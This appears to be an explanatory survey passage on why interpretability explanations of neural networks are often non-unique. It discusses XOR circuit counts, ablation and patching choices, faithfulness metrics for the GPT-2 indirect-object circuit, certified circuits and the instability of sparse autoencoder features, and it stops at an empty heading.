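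The usual test for a what-then-where explanation is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). We run the network on one input, replace an internal value with its value from another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. IIA is the share of swaps that match. The mistaken proposal from earlier was that h₁ already holds the XOR answer and the output copies it. Its predictions are right for 11 of the 16 possible swaps (four inputs to copy h₁ from and four to copy it into), an IIA of 69%. If we instead interpret h₁ as a OR b in the exclusion formula, all 16 predictions are right.

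### The counts for XOR

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to one small network that they had trained on XOR:

| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| where-then-what | circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly | 85 |
| where-then-what | average readings per perfect circuit | 535.8 |
| what-then-where | perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the total of more than 45,000 explanations mentioned earlier. So the network has many perfect circuits, each with many interpretations. A mapping states which neurons hold each of the algorithm's intermediate values, and it is minimal if it needs every neuron it includes. Even a researcher who already knows which algorithm to look for can find it in several places.

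Some of these explanations differ only trivially. An appendix examines another XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits. Two of the formulas it lists use the same neurons and can be converted into each other with De Morgan's law, which rewrites NOT (a AND b) as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The totals may include some relabellings like this, although the paper's definition treats them as a single explanation. Relabelling k neurons can turn one reading into 2ᵏ, so the number of distinct readings could be far below 535.8.

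Relabelling does not affect the count of 85, because those circuits consist of different parts of the network. Some could be larger versions of others, with unnecessary parts added, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after we keep only the minimal ones.

The count of 85 includes every circuit in the network, but the numbers of readings and mappings are lower bounds because they depend on which forms of explanation the search allows. For example, the 159 mappings cover only two algorithms, and allowing more algorithms or larger mappings could only increase the total.

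### Size, tasks and images

Larger networks had more explanations. This can happen, for example, when a version of the sum network has several copies of each hidden unit. If the copies keep their original output weights, a set of units computes XOR whenever it includes at least one copy of h₁ and at least as many copies of h₂ as of h₁.

| Copies of each unit | Perfect sets of units | Smallest perfect sets |
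| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 9 |

All of these circuits use the exclusion formula, so they are different possible locations for the same algorithm. Units in a trained network are rarely exact copies, but they can be similar enough to replace one another.

The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, perhaps because the tasks left fewer spare units. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They found explanations even in untrained networks, whose weights are random.

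### Two formulas for the same activations

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about this work, describes a network whose activations fit both XOR formulas. Its three hidden units approximately compute h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = a AND b. The output is on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds one half.

In the post, two students explain the network by grouping this sum differently. Alice gets the two-case formula by writing it as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). The first bracket equals a AND NOT b, the second equals NOT a AND b, and the output is on if either is 1. Bob gets the exclusion formula by using 1 − h₃, which equals NOT (a AND b), and h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which equals a OR b. The output is on only if both are 1.

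Swapping values between inputs doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both have an IIA of 100%. If we treat Alice's two brackets as variables and set them to any pair of bits, the output unit computes their OR. If we do the same with Bob's, it computes their AND.

The post concludes that whether a true mechanism exists is subjective. A weaker conclusion also fits the example. At the level of individual neurons, the output unit computes in one step whether h₃ is off and at least one of its other two inputs is on. Alice and Bob each divide that step into smaller gates and disagree about intermediate results that no neuron computes. A rule that every variable must be a single neuron would exclude both explanations, but it would also exclude correct explanations of networks that spread a variable over several neurons.

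### Two pathways to one output

Redundancy causes a different kind of tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a network that copies its input bit X into two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. Keeping or removing each of A and B gives four possible circuits. The table assumes that X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last column averages over five equally weighted questions: what the network outputs normally, and what it outputs when we force A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

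| Units kept | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | Error without interventions | Error over all five questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0, 0 | 50% | 70% |
| A | 0, 1 | 0% | 20% |
| B | 0, 1 | 0% | 20% |
| A and B | 0, 1 | 0% | 0% |

Exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, so without interventions, no preference that treats them alike can choose between A and B. This includes a preference for smaller circuits. At this stage, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway is enough, instead of picking one.

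Interventions on single units break the tie. The five questions and two inputs make ten cases, and the circuit with only A is wrong in two of them. One is the case described earlier, where X = 0 and we force B to 1. In the other, X = 1 and we force A to 0, so the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1 because of B. The circuit with only B fails in the same two cases with A and B swapped.

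Researchers have to compare the results of interventions with each circuit's predictions. Someone who set A to zero, then restored it and set B to zero, would see no change in the output either time. They might conclude that neither unit matters and choose the empty circuit, which is the worst of the four.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

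The paper argues that interpretability researchers risk similar mistakes and should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher tries only some inputs and interventions, and a different sample might lead to a different circuit. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with resampled data and other settings, and reporting how much the result varies. It also recommends reporting how much error remains in the best explanation and listing any other explanations that fit equally well.

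They should also run the same method on a control that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found, such as a network with the same architecture but random weights. If N random networks give scores and k of them are at least as high as the trained network's score, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

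The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layers in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

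Some findings hold up under the control. Another experiment trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model's initial representations of the words already explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after they passed through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than these random layers, so training had either added geographical information or preserved information that random layers lose.

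Random controls can show that a result depends on training, but not that it is unique. In the two-pathway network, circuits A and B could both beat random controls and still tie with each other. The paper calls correcting the false discoveries that such controls expose a low bar, and says that better estimates of uncertainty don't by themselves make an explanation identifiable. A researcher can also choose the questions or the list of candidates so that a favoured explanation wins. The paper would require researchers to state these choices, so that readers can treat them as assumptions.

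### Which circuit is it?

The blog series "Which Circuit is it?" applies increasingly demanding tests to the circuits in a small network trained on XOR. Two of the best candidates, numbered 34 and 44, keep different sets of units, but comparing their outputs could not tell them apart, even with noisy inputs and inputs far outside the training data.

*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post, turns to interventions. It changes units inside and outside each circuit, using both normal and extreme values:

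| Units changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| inside the circuit | 34 matches the network slightly better | most circuits pass |
| outside the circuit | both pass | all circuits fail |

Circuit 34 does best on average, but only because of one small difference. The extreme changes inside the circuit are uninformative, probably because the network's tanh units give almost the same output for any large input. The failures outside the circuit show that the excluded units can still affect the output. These failures may not count against the circuit as an account of normal behaviour, since the units never take such extreme values on the inputs the network was built for.

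The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swaps values between runs on two inputs with different answers, which it calls the clean and corrupted inputs. It treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and gives each circuit four scores:

| Score | Input the network runs on | Values copied from the other input | What should happen if the circuit is right |
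| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sufficiency | corrupted | the circuit's | the clean answer returns |
| necessity | clean | the circuit's | the clean answer disappears |
| completeness | corrupted | the environment's | the clean answer does not return |
| independence | clean | the environment's | the clean answer remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but Circuit 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence. A researcher who tested only the circuit's own units, without changing the environment, could not have separated the top candidates.

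Versions of circuit 34 that keep the same units but remove different connections between them are still tied, with the same four scores. This may be a limit of the test, since swapping the values of whole units gives the same result whichever connections a circuit is said to use. Changing the signal along one connection at a time might separate some of them. The post instead suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit, and its stated next step is to look at the weights.

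### Do toy networks exaggerate the problem?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks and tasks may be too simple for us to learn much from them about large models. XOR has only four inputs, and there are only 16 possible functions of two bits, so a circuit could easily match XOR by accident. A harder task rules out more of these accidental matches. Two findings support this objection. The number of explanations falls when a network learns several gates, and *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks trained on various Boolean tasks, simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits.

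But the same study found that wider hidden layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn much harder tasks. These two differences have opposite effects on the number of equivalent circuits, and the toy experiments don't show which effect is stronger. The MNIST result makes it less likely that the problem comes only from having four inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the number of candidate circuits grows so quickly with depth and width that large models must contain very different circuits with nearly the same effect.

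Méloux and colleagues counted only perfect circuits in their XOR network, but researchers studying a language model usually have to accept an approximate match. Any circuit that passes a strict test also passes a looser version of it, so a large model could have more candidate circuits than a count of perfect ones would suggest.

The figure of 85 circuits therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many a language model contains. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general assumption that a circuit with perfect fidelity must be the only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Researchers have to measure how often rival explanations occur in real models, and the frequency can vary within one model. Yavuz found that in pre-trained language models, alternative groups of neurons were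 common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

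## Faithfulness tests for circuits in language models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for a promising one and then test it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

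A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an MLP and 12 attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so we can draw the model as a graph with a connection from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these components or connections.

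### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but, along chosen connections only, replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that head was helping to produce the answer through those connections. They then looked for heads that influenced those they had just found.

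The resulting circuit has 26 heads and carries out a simple algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the model from attending to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To check the last step, the researchers fed name movers the representation of a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

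The algorithm relies on spotting the repeated name, so if GPT-2 runs it, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the claim that GPT-2 relies on repetition, but it doesn't test which heads are involved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

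*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts at the output, replaces the signal along one connection at a time, and deletes that connection if the model's output barely changes. It then does the same for the components that remain connected.

### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers call the three kinds of ablation zero ablation, mean ablation and, when the new value comes from another input, resampling ablation. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the answer is Mary and 9 when it is John, and the next component subtracts 10. A positive result favours Mary. On a sentence whose answer is Mary, the methods give:

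| Ablation | Value written in | Result after subtracting 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 11 | 1 |
| zero | 0 | −10 |
| mean | 10 | 0 |
| resampling, from a John sentence | 9 | −1 |

Mean ablation removes the information about which name is right, while resampling replaces it with information favouring the wrong name. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which the next component relies on, so the large drop is weak evidence about names.

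Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, because zero is an arbitrary replacement and gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name should come next. Some researchers prefer resampling, which substitutes the component's output on another input, because an average may be a value that the component never produces.

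### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the researcher ablates everything outside a circuit C, and let F(M) be the average for the whole model. Wang and colleagues test a circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in C, removing K from the circuit and from the model should leave them with similar scores, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
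- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score a lot.

This faithfulness test compares only the average outputs of the circuit and the full model, so a circuit can pass it while doing much better than the model on some sentences and much worse on others.

The other two tests deal with redundancy. In a model that joins two redundant pathways with OR, like the one in the previous section, either pathway alone is perfectly faithful. But suppose we choose the first pathway as the circuit and take K to be that whole pathway. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still works through the second pathway, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit with both pathways is complete. It is also minimal, because every component of the first pathway becomes necessary once we remove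 the second, even though removing one component from the full circuit has no effect.

The 26-head circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance. Every head also passes the minimality test, which sets a fairly weak requirement of an effect of at least 1% of the original difference. Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a search designed to find large gaps found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something important.

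A simpler circuit without some of the redundant heads scored better on faithfulness, with an error of only 0.1, so a researcher who compared only faithfulness would have chosen it. But it was clearly less complete, since there were large gaps even for random subsets.

### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all the name mover heads, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They selected eight of these backup heads, which behave differently from one another on normal inputs. Four already act much like name movers, and one attends more to the repeated name. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, but they didn't test this. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in other language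 models in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

A tiny network shows why backups are easy to miss. Let A copy an input bit X, let B = ReLU(X − A), and let the output be A + B. On normal inputs B is always zero, so it appears to do nothing. If we set A to zero, B becomes X and the output stays the same, so A appears to do nothing either. If we set A to its average of ½, the output is still 1 when X is 1, but when X is 0 it rises from 0 to ½. The choice of ablation therefore affects whether A seems to matter.

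We can leave B out of the description if we only want to know how the network handles normal inputs, but we need to include it to predict what happens when someone removes A.

### Removing parts and restoring parts

Researchers can also run an ablation in reverse. In noising, they run the model on a normal sentence and replace one component's output with its value on a corrupted sentence. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted sentence and restore one component's output to its value on the normal sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two methods can identify different components.

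Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the normal sentence and both 0 on the corrupted one. A third component combines them:

| Combination | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | output switches off | no effect |
| A OR B | no effect | output switches on |
| A + B | output falls | output rises |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND because removing either one switches it off. It misses both inputs of an OR because either one alone keeps it on. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR but misses both inputs of an AND, because restoring one input is enough to switch on an OR but not an AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes this difference to where each method starts, since noising begins with every input on and denoising with every input off.

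*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) identifies which inputs the smallest circuits must include. To reproduce the behaviour, a circuit needs every input of each AND and sum, but only one input of each OR. For its removal from the model to destroy the behaviour, a circuit needs every input of each OR and sum, but only one input of each AND. There may therefore be many equally small circuits. With ten separate two-input ORs, for example, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits of the same size reproduce the behaviour.

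When either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior, ACDC keeps only the one it tests second. If it tests A first, removing A has no effect, so it deletes A. B is now necessary, so ACDC keeps it. A researcher who combines noising with denoising can find both components but may still miss backups that activate only after several removals.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind every ablation test:

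- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to write in
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove information or restore it
- whether to do so inside or outside the circuit

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole components at specific token positions. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores, while resampling and ablating at every position gave lower ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The test that best matched the proposed circuit ablated specific connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

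Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores. They also found that scores vary very widely between sentences, so the circuit and the model disagree in many cases despite the overall score of 87%.

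Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys the position information, so it counts as part of the circuit under that ablation, but not under resampling, because replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing.

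Earlier researchers had tested ACDC and two other search methods on this network. They treated the circuit that zero ablation requires as the correct answer, and the methods seemed to make mistakes because they used resampling or approximated it. Miller and colleagues found that all three methods perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires. They conclude that a set of inputs doesn't define a unique best circuit until a researcher also chooses the ablation and the metric.

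### Groups of neurons that pass the usual checks

Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons by showing that removing it changes the answer while removing random neurons does not. Yavuz shows that this evidence can mislead. Setting a group of 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's margin, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group.

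These results don't show that the neurons store facts about capitals. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the order of the answers. The neurons' values typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53, so swapping in values from other questions made little difference. The control with random neurons could not have revealed this.

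In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote them with the values they had on the simpler question of who the main character is. An answer "flips" if the model then ranks the intermediate answer above the right one.

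| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Answers flipped by random neurons | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, so the results in the last column are exhaustive for those groups. They still depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected, and other neurons in the model might also be sufficient. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

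Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers where the model's starting margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. This pattern is also to be expected, because many small changes can flip an answer when the model is already close to changing it. Part of the effect comes from disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin substantially. These neurons can therefore flip the answer, but they don't necessarily represent Simba.

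### Changing the inputs but not the task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits mean different computations. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence of random words, some distracting words, and then the beginning of the sequence again. It has to predict the word that came next the first time. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

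One study divided words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. It ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

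These differences are only weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently, because the connections found for only one condition also helped on the other bands. The test started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found for only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where ACDC had found the extra connections and by 73 points on the others. The benefit on the other bands was 97% as large in that model and at least 81% as large in every model. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

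To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. Using the same procedure, they found that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

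Many researchers score circuits more generously by keeping every connection leaving a selected component, including those the search deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

### Changing the analysis

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a circuit, and varies the analysis while keeping the model and task fixed.

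The study returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. It varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted sentences, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random selection of prompts. Every option came from published work. The search crashed under one objective, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and the layers it mainly used.

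Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depended on a widely distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it depended on a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they used, the statements about them differed 27.1% of the time. For random circuits the figure was 38.2%, so the search finds real information, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

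### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are functionally interchangeable, while Mahale concludes that the circuits in the other study are not. Mahale's main evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two circuits are both right or both wrong than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

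Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report higher agreement in the four larger models, 78% to 93%, but this is roughly what we would expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Their circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time on average. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on 92%. The reported agreement therefore doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same examples. The evidence that extra connections help equally on all bands is much stronger, but it concerns average accuracy.

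Mahale's evidence has limits too. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate size chose the right name 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two. We shouldn't expect circuits that can't do the task to agree. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate sizes, but those circuits made few errors to compare. Mahale also mixed circuits from different ablations and metrics, which Miller and colleagues argue can define different tasks.

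Both conclusions may be right. Circuits found with the same settings can have the same average accuracy on every group of inputs, while circuits found with different settings fail on different examples. Calculating kappa for the 75 copying circuits and testing Mahale's circuits with one ablation at a time would help show how much the studies disagree.

A circuit's errors on individual examples matter for explaining the model. GPT-2 almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so when a circuit does the reverse, it usually fails to match the model. If two circuits do this on different sentences, each leaves out something the model uses, and they may leave out different things.

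### What a certificate covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against one source of variation, the choice of example inputs. Its method works with any search algorithm whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples. It makes 1,000 copies of the dataset, deletes each example from each copy with probability p, and runs the search on every copy. The method includes a component in the circuit if the search selects it with probability above a threshold τ, such as 95%, and excludes it if the search rejects it with probability above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit.

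The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is the largest whole number with

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

To see why, suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The change can therefore lower the probability of selecting a component by at most 1 − pʳ. If the selection probability started above τ, it stays above τ − (1 − pʳ), which is at least one half, so the component still gets a majority of the votes.

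The experiments on image models use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. The language experiments with GPT-2 use p = 0.95 or 0.99, which gives r between 8 and 59. With 100 prompts and p = 0.99, a copy contains only one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues' theorem states that the decision about each certified component stays the same after such a change, with 99.9% confidence. Their proof establishes something slightly weaker, that the majority vote to include or exclude the component stays the same. With the image settings, a component selected 96% of the time could fall to 56% after one substitution. It would keep its majority but fall below the 95% threshold, so a new run would abstain and leave it out. Components on which the method first abstained have no guarantee. The list of components in the certified circuit can therefore change.

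The certificate doesn't cover changes to the ablation, the metric or the search algorithm, which account for much of the variation that Miller and colleagues and Mahale found. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct. A search algorithm that returned the same ten heads whatever the data would receive a certificate for any number of changes to the data. In a model with two redundant pathways, an algorithm that always chose the first would also be stable, but its circuit would be incomplete.

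Certification seems to remove unnecessary components. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary method, and both had perfect accuracy. The results for images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score. The circuits also have very low fidelity to the network on these pictures. The two can give the same answer only where the network is right or the circuits are wrong, which is at most 13% of the pictures.

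## Circuits drawn in learned features

The circuits that researchers found in GPT-2 consist of attention heads, MLPs and neurons, the parts its designers built. These parts often make poor units for an explanation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. One suggested reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores each concept as a direction in its activation space, which lets it store far more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at a time. Researchers therefore try to learn these directions, called features, and draw circuits that connect features instead of neurons.

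### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few features at a time. It computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is a list of activations from one place in the model, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. There are usually many more features than activations. As in an MLP, the Ws and bs are weights and σ is often the ReLU. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a training objective of the form

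L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

plus a term that some versions use to revive features that never activate. The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations x̂. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

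A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore serve as a substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes what the activations contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this substitute to split circuits into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input.

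### How the units change the circuit

Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. Both can rebuild the activations for every coloured shape. But a later unit that detects blue squares has two inputs, "blue" and "square", in a circuit drawn with the small dictionary, and only one, "blue square", in a circuit drawn with the larger one.

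The penalty is lower for the nine-feature dictionary. Suppose blue and square are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. The six-feature dictionary then has a total strength of 2 on a blue square, while the nine-feature dictionary uses one diagonal direction with strength √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with enough features may therefore merge colour and shape even if the model handles them separately.

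If two features always occur together, only their sum appears in the data, just as only μ₁ − μ₂ did in the earlier example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

### Different dictionaries from one model

If SAEs found the features a model uses, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means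 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains only one SAE is probably missing some interpretable features.

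Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the same layer of GPT-2, and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. But features in larger SAEs can also be split into more basic ones. When Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, it broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

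Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the differences between runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

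The unstable features tend to fall within the same region of activation space in every run. If a model's activations fill a plane, for example, three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any point in it with at most two of them active, and so can three features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest features in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none count as shared, although both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data, but they don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

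Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found particular features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE nearly equaled the larger run's reconstruction quality, but only 2% of its features closely matched the larger run's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper also proves that the features will eventually match as the data grow, but the proof relies on the disputed assumption that all the best solutions have the same features.

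### Features in random networks

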